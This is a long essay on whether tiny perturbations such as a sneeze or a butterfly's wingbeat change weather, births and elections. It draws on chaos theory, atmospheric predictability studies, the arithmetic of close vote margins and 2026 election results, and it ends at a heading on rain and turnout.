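# Do tiny perturbations change elections, markets and the course of history?

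## What it means for a small event to change an outcome

The butterfly effect is the idea that a tiny event can alter a large one much later. For instance, a sneeze in March could determine whether a hurricane strikes Florida in September. The butterfly comes from *Predictability*, a 1972 talk in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. People have since applied the idea to elections, stock markets and wars, often loosely. This causes some confusion, because the claim that the sneeze caused the hurricane can mean either of two things.

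The claim that a sneeze caused a hurricane can mean two things. The first is that the hurricane that struck would not have done so if nobody had sneezed. Here the perturbation (any small change in conditions or behaviour) changed the result, so what happened differs from what would have happened without it. The second is that sneezing makes hurricanes more likely. Here the perturbation shifts the odds in a particular direction, so anyone who knew of the connection could in principle sneeze, or refrain, to steer the weather.

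A small event can change a result without changing the odds. If someone about to toss a coin sneezes, they may toss it a moment later with slightly different force and get heads when it would otherwise have landed tails. The sneeze changed the result, but the coin was fair throughout. Lorenz thought the same was true of the weather. He pointed out that if a flap of a butterfly's wings can help to generate a tornado, it can equally well help to prevent one, and so can every other flap by that butterfly and by millions of others. He proposed that over the years such disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order in which they occur.

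### Two worlds, or two ranges of worlds

The sneeze and the hurricane come from an argument on an internet forum about the safety of artificial intelligence. One participant imagined a machine that answers a question with "yes". The person reading the answer sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Another participant accepted that a sneeze may be causally connected to a hurricane but denied that it changes the hurricane's probability, since a vast number of other influences of similar size, many of them random, also affect whether the storm forms. A third disagreed, arguing that if two universes were identical except for the sneeze, one would get the hurricane and the other would not. On this view, the hurricane's "background probability" only reflects people's ignorance of what will happen.

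The objector was comparing two fully specified worlds. The defender was comparing two ranges of possible worlds, all those with a sneeze and all those without one, and asking whether hurricanes are more common in one range than in the other.

A small change can flip an outcome while barely changing an observer's probability for it. Suppose the outcome is whether the sum of a long list of whole numbers is odd or even. Raising any one number by one flips the outcome, so in the fully specified list every number is decisive. Now suppose an observer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about whether each of the other numbers is odd or even, independently for each number. Raising one number by one then changes the observer's probability of an odd total by at most 0.8 to the power of n, where n is how many other numbers there are. That is about 1.2 percentage points when n is 20 and about two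 parts in ten billion when n is 100. If a fair coin toss determines whether any one number on the list is odd or even, the change is exactly zero.

The objector on the forum accepted the arithmetic but was not persuaded by it, arguing that an extreme example is meant to show what is possible in principle. That side also offered a better example, in which the machine's "yes" completes a mathematical proof, the proof makes possible a piece of applied physics, and the physics leads to a new technology for producing energy. A good enough forecaster could follow that chain, so the answer shifts the odds of the technology, and no amount of randomness elsewhere cancels the shift. The example shows that small acts can sometimes shift odds, but it doesn't show that a sneeze can, because a sneeze's consequences have no predictable direction.

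In *Causation Beyond Manipulation* (2025), the philosopher Brett Park explains how a tornado can depend on a butterfly's flap even though the flap doesn't change the tornado's probability. He holds the rest of the atmosphere in its exact actual state and considers all the slightly different ways the butterfly might have flapped, and all the ways it might have kept still. He compares each set to a cookie, in which the sprinkles are the starting points that lead to a tornado a month later and the dough is the rest. In a chaotic system, after enough time, the sprinkles are tiny and scattered through both cookies in the same proportion. The tornado is therefore equally likely whether the butterfly flaps or keeps still, but a tiny change in how it does either can change the result. Park writes that changing almost anything in the distant past amounts to a "re-roll" of the dice. He is correcting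 a mistake that specialists also make, and he cites the philosopher Barry Loewer, who thought the butterfly made a difference to the storm's probability.

A perturbation of this kind re-randomises the unpredictable part of an outcome without changing the outcome's probability. Park contrasts this with a sneeze in London moments before a tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze does not change the tornado's probability either, but only because the tornado happens with or without it. So showing that a small event left the odds unchanged does not settle whether it changed the result.

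*Does butterfly affect?*, a post by a blogger who works in complexity science, makes the fullest case for comparing ranges of worlds. The blogger argued that small random disturbances constantly affect real systems and that the effect of one butterfly will typically not rise above them, so the butterfly does not cause a hurricane in any reasonable sense. The post gives the example of a pot of supercooled water, which is still liquid below its freezing point and which any speck of dust can cause to freeze. If one speck had not done it, another would have a moment later.

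A commenter rightly objected that supercooled water is the opposite of chaos. Every push sends the pot into the same state, so taking away the speck barely matters, whereas every number in the long sum matters. The pot is a case of absorption, in which a small difference shrinks until the outcome is the same as it would have been. The blogger had also cited Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who formalised causal reasoning. The commenter answered that a counterfactual in Pearl's sense does hold everything else fixed, while averaging over possible worlds is what Pearl calls an intervention. If so, Pearl's theory covers both questions, and much of the disagreement is about which of them the word "cause" should refer to.

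What counts as changing an outcome matters in practice to designers of AI agents. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) look for a definition of "low impact" that would keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively, even if its goal were badly chosen. If every act changes later results everywhere, penalizing an AI for changing results cannot separate harmless acts from disastrous ones, but penalizing it for changing the odds of those results perhaps can.

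### Contingent in detail, robust at large

Historians and philosophers discuss the same problem under the name of contingency. In *Historical Contingency* (1997), Yemima Ben-Menahem defined contingency as sensitivity to initial conditions. The more an event depends on small differences in what came before, the more contingent and the less necessary it is. Contingency in this sense is distinct from chance. An abstract for the conference *Necessity and Possibility in Science* describes her approach as the most prevalent in the epistemology of the historical sciences.

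Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, uses bundles of timelines to explain how contingency differs from chance. A bundle is a set of possible histories that start close together. Even if each history has only one possible future, the set is contingent when the histories spread apart, so that a slight difference at the start becomes a large one at the end. The set is not contingent when the histories draw together, and they may even end in identical situations. Histories that branch at random may also converge, so randomness does not guarantee contingency.

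How contingent an event looks also depends on how somebody describes it. Bouterse's example is Franz Ferdinand, the Austro-Hungarian archduke whose assassination preceded the First World War. Saying that someone tried to kill him in June 1914 is compatible with his death and with his survival. Adding that he died rules out the histories in which he leads Austria-Hungary's armies. A determinist could still hold either that the war also comes in nearby histories in which he lives or that it doesn't. Northcott (2026), in *Historical Necessity*, likewise defines necessity through causal sensitivity and concludes that it belongs to historical explanations, always relative to something, and not to history itself. Whether the war was inevitable therefore depends on how we describe the war and which variations in the conditions before it we consider.

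This is how one event can be contingent in its details and robust in its broad outcome, meaning its outcome described coarsely. Minute accidents determine which speck of dust freezes the supercooled pot, and in which second, but they hardly affect whether the pot freezes by evening. A coarse description does not guarantee robustness, though. "Odd or even" is about as coarse as a description can get, and any number in the list can flip it. A broad outcome is robust only where many different details lead to it.

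### The arithmetic of a fresh draw

Suppose an outcome, such as a candidate's victory, has probability p, and a perturbation causes its unpredictable part to be drawn again, independently. The result changes if the candidate would have won without the perturbation but loses with it, which has probability p(1−p), or would have lost without it but wins with it, which has probability (1−p)p. The perturbation therefore changes the result with probability 2p(1−p).

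| Probability of the outcome, p | Chance that a fresh draw changes the result, 2p(1−p) | If the outcome did happen, chance that it would not have without the perturbation, 1−p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | about 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | about 0.02 | 0.99 |

The two halves of the sum are equal, so the perturbation is exactly as likely to bring the outcome about as to prevent it. Lorenz made the same point about tornadoes. The chance of a changed result never exceeds one half, and it falls quickly as the outcome becomes nearly certain.

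The bottom row explains much of the butterfly effect's mystique. Suppose the chance that a hurricane hits a given town in a given week is 0.01. A sneeze long beforehand has only about a 2 per cent chance of changing whether the town is hit. But once the hurricane has struck, the odds are 99 to 1 that it would have missed without the sneeze. Park makes the same point about tornadoes, arguing that a tornado at one place and time is so improbable that it very probably would not have occurred if the butterfly had kept still. In hindsight, a rare disaster seems to depend equally on every small event that came long before it.

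With more than two possible results, the chance that two independent draws differ is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose a storm is equally likely to follow any of 100 tracks, 90 of which reach land. A fresh draw changes the track with probability 0.99, but it changes whether the storm reaches land with probability only 0.18.

Taking p from a forecaster can overstate the chance that a perturbation changes the outcome. Part of the forecaster's doubt concerns facts that are already fixed but unknown, and a perturbation does not change those. If a tossed coin lies under a cup, an observer rightly gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the formula would then give a sneeze an even chance of changing the result. The real chance is zero, because the coin has already landed.

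Elections show it less starkly. Say that polls conflict on the eve of a vote, and that public opinion is in one of two states. In one, the candidate would win nine out of ten fresh draws; in the other, one out of ten. A forecaster who cannot tell which state holds should say 0.5, for which the formula gives an even chance of a changed result. The real chance is 0.18 in either state. In general, write q for the probability of the outcome once the fixed facts are in place. A well-calibrated forecaster's p is the average of q over the possible facts, and the average chance of a changed result works out as 2p(1−p) minus twice the variance of q. Variance is never negative, so the forecaster's figure gives only an upper limit. (An overconfident forecaster, who says 0.99 where 0.9 would be right, can of course set the limit too low.)

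How much is already fixed depends on when the perturbation comes and how long it has to spread. Park's sneeze in London comes moments before the tornado, when everything that matters is in place and q is 1. If the sneeze came early enough, much less would be fixed.

The limit also assumes a forecaster who cannot see the part that chance redraws. One reader of *Does butterfly affect?* argued that noise reflects an observer's uncertainty and is not a feature of the world, and that a weather predictor that tracked every wingflap on the globe could find that a single flap meaningfully changes the chance of a tornado. In a deterministic world, a perfect predictor would give every hurricane a probability of 0 or 1, so the formula would yield zero even though a sneeze could still change the outcome. The formula's p should therefore be the proportion of slightly different starting points that lead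 to the outcome (the share of sprinkles in Park's cookie), with everything that a small perturbation cannot reach held fixed.

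## How a small disturbance spreads through weather and births

The sneeze in London came too late to affect a tornado that was moments away. A sneeze a month earlier would have had time to affect the weather, and then the lives of people whose plans depend on it. The strongest argument that every act changes history is that such effects eventually change when people conceive children, and from then on different people are born.

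### From an eddy to a storm system

In 1961 Lorenz was running a computer model of the weather with about a dozen variables. When he entered one value as .506 instead of .506127, the model produced a very different forecast, according to *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* (Campbell, 2025).

In a simple chaotic system, a small error or disturbance grows exponentially. If it starts at size δ and grows at rate λ, it reaches size Δ after a time of (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). Each halving of the starting size adds the same amount of time, with no upper limit on the total, so a forecaster with good enough measurements could predict as far ahead as they liked.

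The atmosphere is harder to predict than that because it contains motions of many sizes, from small eddies inside a cloud to storm systems a thousand kilometres across. Lorenz noted in his 1972 talk that small errors in the large patterns double in about three days, while errors in the positions of single clouds double in hours or less. After a day or so, the errors in the clouds cause errors in the large patterns, which then grow as if they had been there from the start.

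In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, imagines a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and predicts storm systems seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model include smaller motions, but errors in those motions grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds only 1.75 days. The total range is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) days, which never exceeds 14 however small the boxes become.

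Lorenz had reached the same conclusion in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969). With the values he chose, cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. Shrinking the initial error did not extend these limits, so even an extremely faint disturbance, such as the sneeze, can reach the largest patterns within weeks.

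Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, tested the idea with a global model whose roughly 37 million cells, spaced 4 kilometres apart, were fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms. Judt ran the model once, then again after adding random noise of about a hundredth of a degree to the temperatures, far less than any observation error. In the first 12 hours the two runs drifted apart mainly where there were storms, along weather fronts and in the tropical rain belt. By day 5 the difference had spread through the whole troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where weather happens. Storm systems outside the tropics then doubled it roughly every day and a half.

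On day 17 the two runs differed about as much as the weather on two randomly chosen days of the same season. Judt ran three such comparisons, but only one was long enough to reach that point, so the paper puts the limit at two to three weeks.

Some recent work with AI weather models suggests that the limit is longer than two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI forecasting model, and obtained useful forecasts up to 27.5 days ahead. A strict two-week limit should rule that out for any starting conditions.

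However, AI models are poor evidence about what happens to tiny disturbances. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) found that two physics-based models reproduced the rapid growth of tiny disturbances, but none of the AI models it tested did. Palmer suggests this is because errors in the finest motions are already about as large as they can get in the AI models' training data, so the data don't show them growing. The long forecasts remain a puzzle. For history, though, it matters little whether the weather takes two weeks or five to become different.

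### Whether a butterfly is big enough

Judt's noise covered the whole globe, whereas a butterfly disturbs the air in one place. Lorenz suspected that the influence of a wingbeat might spread in turbulent air but not in calm air, and might never cross the equator.

Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, a letter replying to Palmer, concluded that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas. Pielke's *Can a Butterfly in Brazil Really Cause a Tornado in Texas?* gives the reasoning. A disturbance can grow only if it gains energy of motion faster than viscosity, the internal friction of the air, turns that energy into heat. Viscosity dominates at scales of about 0.1 to 10 millimetres, and a wingbeat is close to 10 millimetres, so its energy disappears almost immediately. A thunderstorm in Brazil, however, can affect weather far away. The three could not say how large a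 disturbance must be to avoid dying out this way.

Palmer (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, called their model plausible but heuristic, and said nobody had rigorously proved or disproved the effect. He also said recent work on turbulence suggested that large circulations may be sensitive even to the motions of individual molecules. A year later, neither side had changed its view much. Pielke told Campbell that the answer was "a categorical NO", and Shen called the butterfly a metaphor.

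In *Growth of small localized perturbations in Surface Quasi-Geostrophic turbulence*, Valadão, Cencini and colleagues (2026) simulated a simplified, two-dimensional version of a rotating atmosphere and disturbed it at one point at a time. The energy of the disturbance fell at first, then grew exponentially after a delay that varied a great deal. A disturbance that began between vortices usually recovered quickly, while one that began inside a vortex could stay trapped there. Smaller disturbances took longer to recover on average.

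Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, used a shell model, which reduces turbulence to a couple of dozen interacting speeds, one for each size of eddy. They disturbed only the finest scales, where viscosity dominates. The disturbance could shrink by several orders of magnitude before it grew, reaching its low point after about 8.5 turnover times of the smallest eddies. By the paper's scaling formulas, the low point would come within a few hundredths of a second in a wind of 10 metres per second with eddies up to a kilometre across.

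So Pielke's team was right that a tiny disturbance dies down at first, but in these models it later grows again. The models are crude, and the shell model has no spatial layout, so their results may not hold in real air. Pielke's side could also still argue that the disturbance may shrink until nobody could distinguish it from thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules.

Even turning into heat may not erase the wingbeat's effect. Heat is the motion of molecules, and a wingbeat that has turned into heat leaves those molecules moving differently than they otherwise would have. If Palmer is right that individual molecules can matter, this is enough to change the later weather, as countless other small disturbances would, but it would not change the odds of any particular outcome. In the shell model, two runs that started identically and differed only in their thermal noise also diverged,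 and adding a disturbance weaker than the noise did not change how fast they diverged.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for the argument about history, because people move the air with their bodies, doors and vehicles, all of which are much larger than 10 millimetres. People also disturb one another directly, not only through the weather.

### From the weather to the next generation

Different weather changes many of the small things people do. Rain delays a bus, or a storm cancels a flight and two people who would have met never do. Rain on polling day might also change who votes. Most of these differences would look trivial to someone comparing the two histories, but a trivial difference in the timing of conception produces a different person.

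Gregory Lewis makes this argument in *How fragile was history?*, a post on an effective altruism forum. A woman typically releases one egg a month, and if she conceives, one of about 100 million sperm fertilises it. Lewis argues that trivial things affect which sperm does, including the minute at which the couple have sex, when they last had sex and the temperature of the room. If the couple are delayed, the sperm is therefore in effect picked at random again.

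If all 100 million sperm were equally likely to fertilize the egg, the chance of conceiving the same child would be 1 in 100 million. Some sperm are surely better placed than others, but even if only one in a thousand could realistically succeed, the chance would be 1 in 100,000.

The replacement child behaves differently from the original. This affects the child's descendants and everyone whose day the child slightly alters, including when they conceive. Lewis thinks it is not too wild to suggest that nobody alive today would exist if Genghis Khan's parents had put off sex from one night until the next morning.

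Lewis doesn't estimate how long the change would take to reach everyone, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the disturbance survives and the weather is different everywhere after three weeks. Suppose also that on each day after that, a couple has a 5 per cent chance that the changed weather, or someone it delayed, alters their timing enough to change which sperm succeeds, and that their timing never returns exactly to what it was. After 90 such days, about 1 per cent of couples (0.95 to the power of 90) would still have their original timing.

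| What differs | Time since the disturbance |
|---|---|
| The weather everywhere | about 3 weeks |
| 99 per cent of new conceptions | just under 4 months |
| 99 per cent of new births | just over a year |
| Half of the people alive | about 32 years |
| Practically everyone alive | about 120 years |

The 32-year figure is based on half of the world's people continuing to be younger than about 31, as they are now. The 5 per cent is a guess, but even at 1 per cent a day, nearly all births would be different after about two years.

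The assumption that couples never return to their old timing is more open to question, because routines can absorb part of a disturbance. An alarm clock puts a delayed commuter back on schedule the next morning, but only to within a minute or so. The argument fails only if routines restore the timing closely enough for the same sperm to succeed. That seems very unlikely, though nobody can run the experiment.

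The change could also spread by contact alone. Going from one person whose timing has changed to eight billion takes 33 doublings, which is about a month at one doubling a day and under three years at one a month. The real spread would be slower, because people mostly meet the same few people repeatedly. Before modern shipping, contact would have taken centuries to cross some oceans, while air crosses them within weeks.

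### The scratched nose and the replacement child

The argument seems to imply that the smallest act could cause a catastrophe. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that society should refuse actions that carry a risk of global ruin, so they have to explain why this rule doesn't forbid even scratching one's nose. They call the worry that such a small act could end life on Earth the "Butterfly in China" fallacy.

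They doubt that any single wingbeat can cause a hurricane, partly because chaos in its original sense belongs to systems with only a few variables, while the Earth has a great many fine-scale variables for every large-scale one. This reason is weak because small differences grow fastest in the finest motions, both in Lorenz's work and in Judt's simulations, so having many fine-scale variables makes the weather less predictable rather than more stable.

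Taleb and his co-authors are right that nobody needs to fear scratching their nose, and their other reason is much better. Nature has survived trillions of small variations, so the chance that any one of them destroys everything must be minute. This record is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to observe a variation that had proved fatal. A minute chance of catastrophe doesn't rule out other effects, though, and every scratch could still change next month's weather.

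One reader of Lewis's post argued that a child conceived a day later would resemble the original if the traits that matter most are highly heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for most of the variation in them. Lewis answered that siblings often behave very differently, that intelligence and personality are only moderately heritable, and that the replacement has about an even chance of being the other sex. Another reader replied that siblings exaggerate the difference, because they are also born at different times and grow up in different positions in the family. A further reason to think so is that a child conceived a minute later usually comes from the same egg, and so inherits the same genes from its mother.

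High heritability supports the objection less than it might appear to, though. A swap of sperm changes only genes, so it would not affect a trait that was not heritable at all. In the simplest genetic model, the effects of many genes add up. If genes account for half of the variation in a trait under this model, two children from the same egg and different sperm of the same father would differ, because of the sperm alone, by about a third as much as two strangers do.

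The disturbance keeps spreading even if the person born instead is very similar to the original. An exact copy who came home a minute later would change which children other people conceive, just as a stranger would. Heritability therefore limits how much history changes but doesn't prevent it from changing.

### Different people, similar totals

Even if tiny disturbances change individual results unpredictably, an action can still shift the odds in a predictable way. Lewis's worry that extreme fragility would make it practically impossible to forecast an action's effects, and futile to try to steer the future, overlooks this distinction. One reader compared history to blackjack, in which a competent player wins about 49.5 per cent of the time. A record of wins and losses looks almost exactly like noise, yet the casino can count on making money.

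Another reader considered a donation to a malaria charity, which saves children now and also changes which children are born a generation later. Since nobody can tell whether the later children will be better or worse people, that effect gives no reason for or against donating.

The conception argument doesn't imply that broad outcomes change either. If 10,000 babies are born in a town over several years, and a sneeze beforehand replaces every one of them, about half of the replacements are of a different sex from the originals. But the total number of boys typically changes by only about 70, because the swaps from boy to girl nearly cancel the swaps from girl to boy. Anything that depends on the sum or average of many people's independent traits is similarly stable. Lewis also thought that some very broad predictions, perhaps about population growth, could survive the replacement of every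 individual by a sibling. Differences don't cancel in this way when the outcome depends on one person, such as a hereditary ruler, or on a handful of votes.

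## When a few votes decide an election

An election adds up many separate decisions, and its outcome depends only on which side of a threshold the total falls. A small disturbance barely changes the total, for the same reason that replacing every baby in a town barely changes the number of boys. But if the total is very close to the threshold, a slight change can put someone else in office. Whether a small disturbance can change the outcome therefore depends on how the winning margin compares with the amount by which chance moves the total.

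### The square-root rule

Suppose that n voters are undecided, and that each chooses between candidates A and B as if by an independent toss of a fair coin. A vote for A adds one to A's margin and a vote for B subtracts one. Each undecided voter therefore changes the margin by an amount that averages zero and has a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the margin is n, and its standard deviation, or typical variation, is √n. About two times in three, the undecided voters move the margin by less than √n.

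Quadrupling the number of undecided voters only doubles the variation in the margin, so chance matters less as electorates grow. A hundred undecided voters typically move the margin by 10 votes, a tenth of their number, while a million move it by 1,000, a thousandth of their number.

Few real voters are equally likely to choose either candidate, which mostly makes the variation smaller. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of choosing A contributes a variance of 0.36. A loyal supporter who might stay at home contributes at most 0.25, and one who is certain to turn out contributes none.

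In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes out of about 6 million, and winning Florida made him president. If 5 per cent of those voters, or 300,000 people, were undecided, their choices would typically move the margin by about 548 votes. The 5 per cent is a guess, but an error in it would have a limited effect. With 20 per cent undecided, the margin would typically move by about 1,095 votes, and with 1 per cent, by about 245.

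Suppose a sneeze some weeks earlier had led all 300,000 to toss their coins again. The old and new margins each have a standard deviation of 548 votes, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 548 × √2, or about 775 votes. If we know nothing else about which way the state leaned, the chance that the new margin would be at least 537 votes lower, giving Gore the presidency, is about 24 per cent.

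In Mississippi, by comparison, the Democrat Scott Colom beat Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith in November 2026 in the closest Senate race of the year. *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* (Higham, 2026) gives a margin of 5,611 votes out of roughly 964,000, as the count stood on 12 November. With 5 per cent undecided, the typical variation is about 220 votes, so the 12 November margin was about 26 times as large. Later ballots widened it to 8,031. Even if every voter in the state had tossed a coin, the typical variation would have been under 1,000 votes.

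| Election | Votes, roughly | Typical variation with 5 per cent undecided | Winning margin | Margin divided by variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, president, 2000 | 6,000,000 | 548 | 537 | 1.0 |
| Minnesota, Senate, 2008 | 2,900,000 | 381 | 312 | 0.8 |
| Mississippi, Senate, 2026 (12 November count) | 964,000 | 220 | 5,611 | 26 |
| Alaska, Senate, 2026 | 288,000 | 120 | 12,458 | 104 |
| Spring Lake Park, mayor, 2026 | 2,815 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

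The Democrat Al Franken won the Minnesota race after a recount and a legal challenge. Elections this close are rare, but they can matter a good deal. At the end of 2009 the Senate passed the Affordable Care Act, a major health-care law, with exactly the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and one of them was Franken's.

### How a tied town chose its mayor

Ties mostly happen in small places. In November 2026, Mayor Robert Nelson and his challenger, Halyn Roth, each received 1,401 votes in Spring Lake Park, a suburb of Minneapolis and St Paul. Even if the town had been perfectly balanced, with about 141 undecided voters, the chance of an exact tie would have been about 1 in 30.

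Minnesota law settles such ties by drawing lots. Officials print each name on a slip of paper, put the slips into two small containers and draw one from a bag (Sanders, 2026, *Mayoral race could be decided by which name is drawn from bag*). On 9 November they drew Nelson's name, and Roth asked for a recount.

MPR News' *Spring Lake Park Mayor decision could be taken to court* (2026) reports that the candidates agreed on every ballot but one, which had a clear pen mark in Nelson's oval and a small dot in Roth's. The city administrator, with 25 years of election experience, thought the voter had plainly meant Nelson. The city council, acting as the canvassing board, voted 3 to 1 to throw the ballot out, with Nelson abstaining, and Roth won by one vote. MPR News' *Judge dismisses legal challenge in Spring Lake Park mayor election* (2026) reports that on 3 December a judge dismissed Nelson's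 complaint on technical and jurisdictional grounds without ruling on the ballot, so Roth will take office in January.

Only the draw was random by design, and it may not have affected the result. If Roth's name had come out of the bag, he would have been mayor unless Nelson asked for a recount, and in a recount Roth could have challenged the same ballot. The result depended on how three council members judged a dot of ink.

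Recounts like this one blur the threshold for winning, but a vote is still about as likely to be decisive as it would be with a sharp threshold. Suppose a candidate has to go from 20 votes behind to 20 ahead before victory is certain. Each of those 40 votes then raises the candidate's chance of taking office by an average of one fortieth. But an election is about 40 times as likely to land in that range as on an exact tie, so the two effects cancel.

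Other places did leave the choice to chance. In Atlantic Beach, Florida, two candidates for the city commission still had 3,162 votes each after several recounts. Mix 92.9's *Florida Election Decided By Coin Toss After Candidates Tied Following Recounts* (2026) reports that Jennifer Lagner won the seat in a best-of-three coin toss. Sanders recounts that in Virginia in 2017, a Republican member of the state's House of Delegates successfully challenged one ballot, which turned his defeat into a tie. Officials then drew his name from a bowl, and his party kept control of the chamber as a result. If the hand drawing the name had moved by a centimetre, someone else could have ended up running the chamber.

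### The chance that one vote decides

In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), the statistician Andrew Gelman, the forecaster Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. Most states give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, so one vote is decisive only if the voter's state ties and its electoral votes settle the presidency. Using forecasts made a week before the election, the three researchers multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes would be necessary for victory by the chance that its popular vote would tie in that case. A vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and about a 1 in 60 million chance on average across the country.

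The coin-toss model would make a decisive vote much more likely. In a state with 3 million voters that a forecaster thinks is evenly balanced, with 5 per cent undecided, the model's margin typically varies by about 387 votes, and the chance of an exact tie is roughly 1 in 1,000. But a forecaster's error is usually several percentage points. If it is typically 5 points, or 150,000 votes, the chance of a tie falls to about 1 in 375,000. If the state also has a 1 in 30 chance of settling the presidency, a vote there decides it about once in 11 million elections. I made up these inputs, but they show why the published figure is so small.

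Such cases are also very rare in real elections. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (2003), the economists Casey Mulligan and Charles Hunter examined more than 16,000 elections to the US Congress over almost a century. Only one, in Buffalo in 1910, was won by a single vote. They found seven such wins and two ties among about 40,000 elections to state legislatures. They also found that very close results were rarer than the independent coin-toss model predicts.

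These figures do not limit what a sneeze can do, because a sneeze can lead many people to decide afresh. In Florida, Bush would still have been ahead if Gore had received 536 more votes, so no single extra vote could have changed the result. A sneeze that led 300,000 people to decide afresh would have had about one chance in four of changing it. But unlike a vote, which slightly improves the chosen candidate's odds, the sneeze would not have shifted the odds in a known direction.

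### Why large elections need a shared shock

New Hampshire's 1974 Senate election shows that a large electorate's result can change by much more than independent decisions alone would cause, even when its basic loyalties stay the same. Higham describes how the Republican Louis Wyman first led by 355 votes, then the Democrat John Durkin led by 10 after a recount, then Wyman led by two. A Senate panel spent weeks examining ballots without settling the result. The state held a new election ten months after the original one, and Durkin won by 27,000 votes.

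About 220,000 people had voted the first time. With 5 per cent of them undecided, the margin would typically vary by about 105 votes. The second margin was more than 250 times that, too large a shift to have come from anything that affected voters one at a time.

Influences that reach many voters at once can change the result of an election. If a scandal, a rise in prices or bad weather changes every undecided voter's chance of choosing A from 50 to 51 per cent, the margin moves, on average, by two votes for every hundred undecided voters. In Florida that would be 6,000 votes, about eleven times the coin-toss variation, while in Spring Lake Park it would be about three votes, a quarter of the variation there. The effect of a shared shock grows in proportion to n, the number of undecided voters, whereas the effect of independent choices grows with √n. For this one-point shift the two are equal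 when n is 2,500, which means an electorate of 50,000 if 5 per cent are undecided. In much larger electorates, even a slight shared shock matters more than all the independent choices combined.

Voters who influence one another fall in between. If n undecided voters move in groups of k people who all vote alike, the typical variation is √(kn). For that variation to equal the 5,611 votes in Mississippi, each group would need about 650 members. Couples and families are far smaller than that, and even the members of a large congregation rarely all change their minds together.

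A tiny event can still swing a large election, but only by changing a shared shock. If a sneeze delays a journalist who would otherwise have found a damaging document, millions of people never read the story, and the resulting changes in their votes mostly favor the same candidate.

### The 2026 Senate and the forecasters' doubt

The Senate elections of November 2026 show how shared shocks affect a whole set of races. Democrats, counting two independents who sit with them, went from 47 to 56 of the 100 seats, according to the Associated Press count in Hanson (2026), *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*. Republicans needed 50 seats to keep control, because Vice President JD Vance breaks ties, so six Democratic wins would have had to go the other way. The six closest Democratic wins were in Mississippi, Iowa, Alaska, South Carolina, Ohio and Kansas. The margin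 was more than 4 points in all of them but Mississippi, and 5.4 points in Kansas.

Five months earlier, the contest for the Senate had looked even. Miami Herald's *Republican and Democrat Chances of Winning Every Senate Race Across US* (2026) reported a model by *The Economist* that simulated the elections 25,001 times. Republicans kept the Senate in 52 per cent of the simulations and Democrats won it in 48 per cent, with a median result of 50 seats each. The races then shifted in the same direction.

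| State | Margin forecast in June | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | Democrat by about 9 | Democrat by about 20 |
| New Hampshire | Democrat by about 11 | Democrat by about 14 |
| Maine | Democrat by about 4 | Democrat by about 6 |
| Ohio | Republican by 0.2 | Democrat by about 5 |
| Texas | Republican by about 3 | Democrat by about 12 |

*Map shows the Senate races most likely to determine control* (Stanton, 2026) still listed seven races as toss-ups the day before the vote, and Democrats won all seven. If the races had been independent coin flips, Democrats would have had a 1 in 128 chance of doing so. The shift toward Democrats had limits, since Republicans held Louisiana by under 2 points and Florida by under 3.

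Forecasters had allowed for races moving together in this way. On 26 October Call the Map, a small forecasting site, gave Democrats a 55 per cent chance of control in its *Senate forecast* (2026), and the middle 80 per cent of its simulations ran from 46 to 55 seats. That range spans nine seats. It would have spanned only seven if all 35 races had been independent coin flips, and less than that with most races far from even. The actual result fell one seat outside the forecast range.

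With a forecast so close to even, the formula for a fresh draw allows almost a 50 per cent chance that a perturbation changes who controls the Senate. The real chance that a sneeze on the eve of the vote would do so was practically zero, because no set of independent last-minute decisions could have moved Kansas by 5 points, let alone five other states as well. Nearly all of the remaining doubt was about the opinions voters already held and how well the polls had measured them.

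A sneeze in June could have changed the news over the next five months, and so redrawn some of the shared shocks. The effect depends on how far events between June and November typically move the parties' margin across all the states, which is hard to know. If they typically move it by 4 points, the calculation used for Florida gives about a 17 per cent chance that redrawing them would have left Republicans in control. If they move it by 2 points, the chance is about 3 per cent. Both figures assume that the sneeze redraws every event that mattered, but some causes, such as the president's growing unpopularity, were probably too broad for it to change much.

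## How far trivial events sway voters

A sneeze in early October can change the weather on election day. Because weather reaches every voter in a state at once, rain is the most direct way for a tiny event to affect them all. Whether rain changes the result depends on how strongly voters respond to things that have nothing to do with the candidates. Political scientists have argued about this for two decades, in studies of rain, ballot layouts, football results and shark attacks.

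### Rain and turnout

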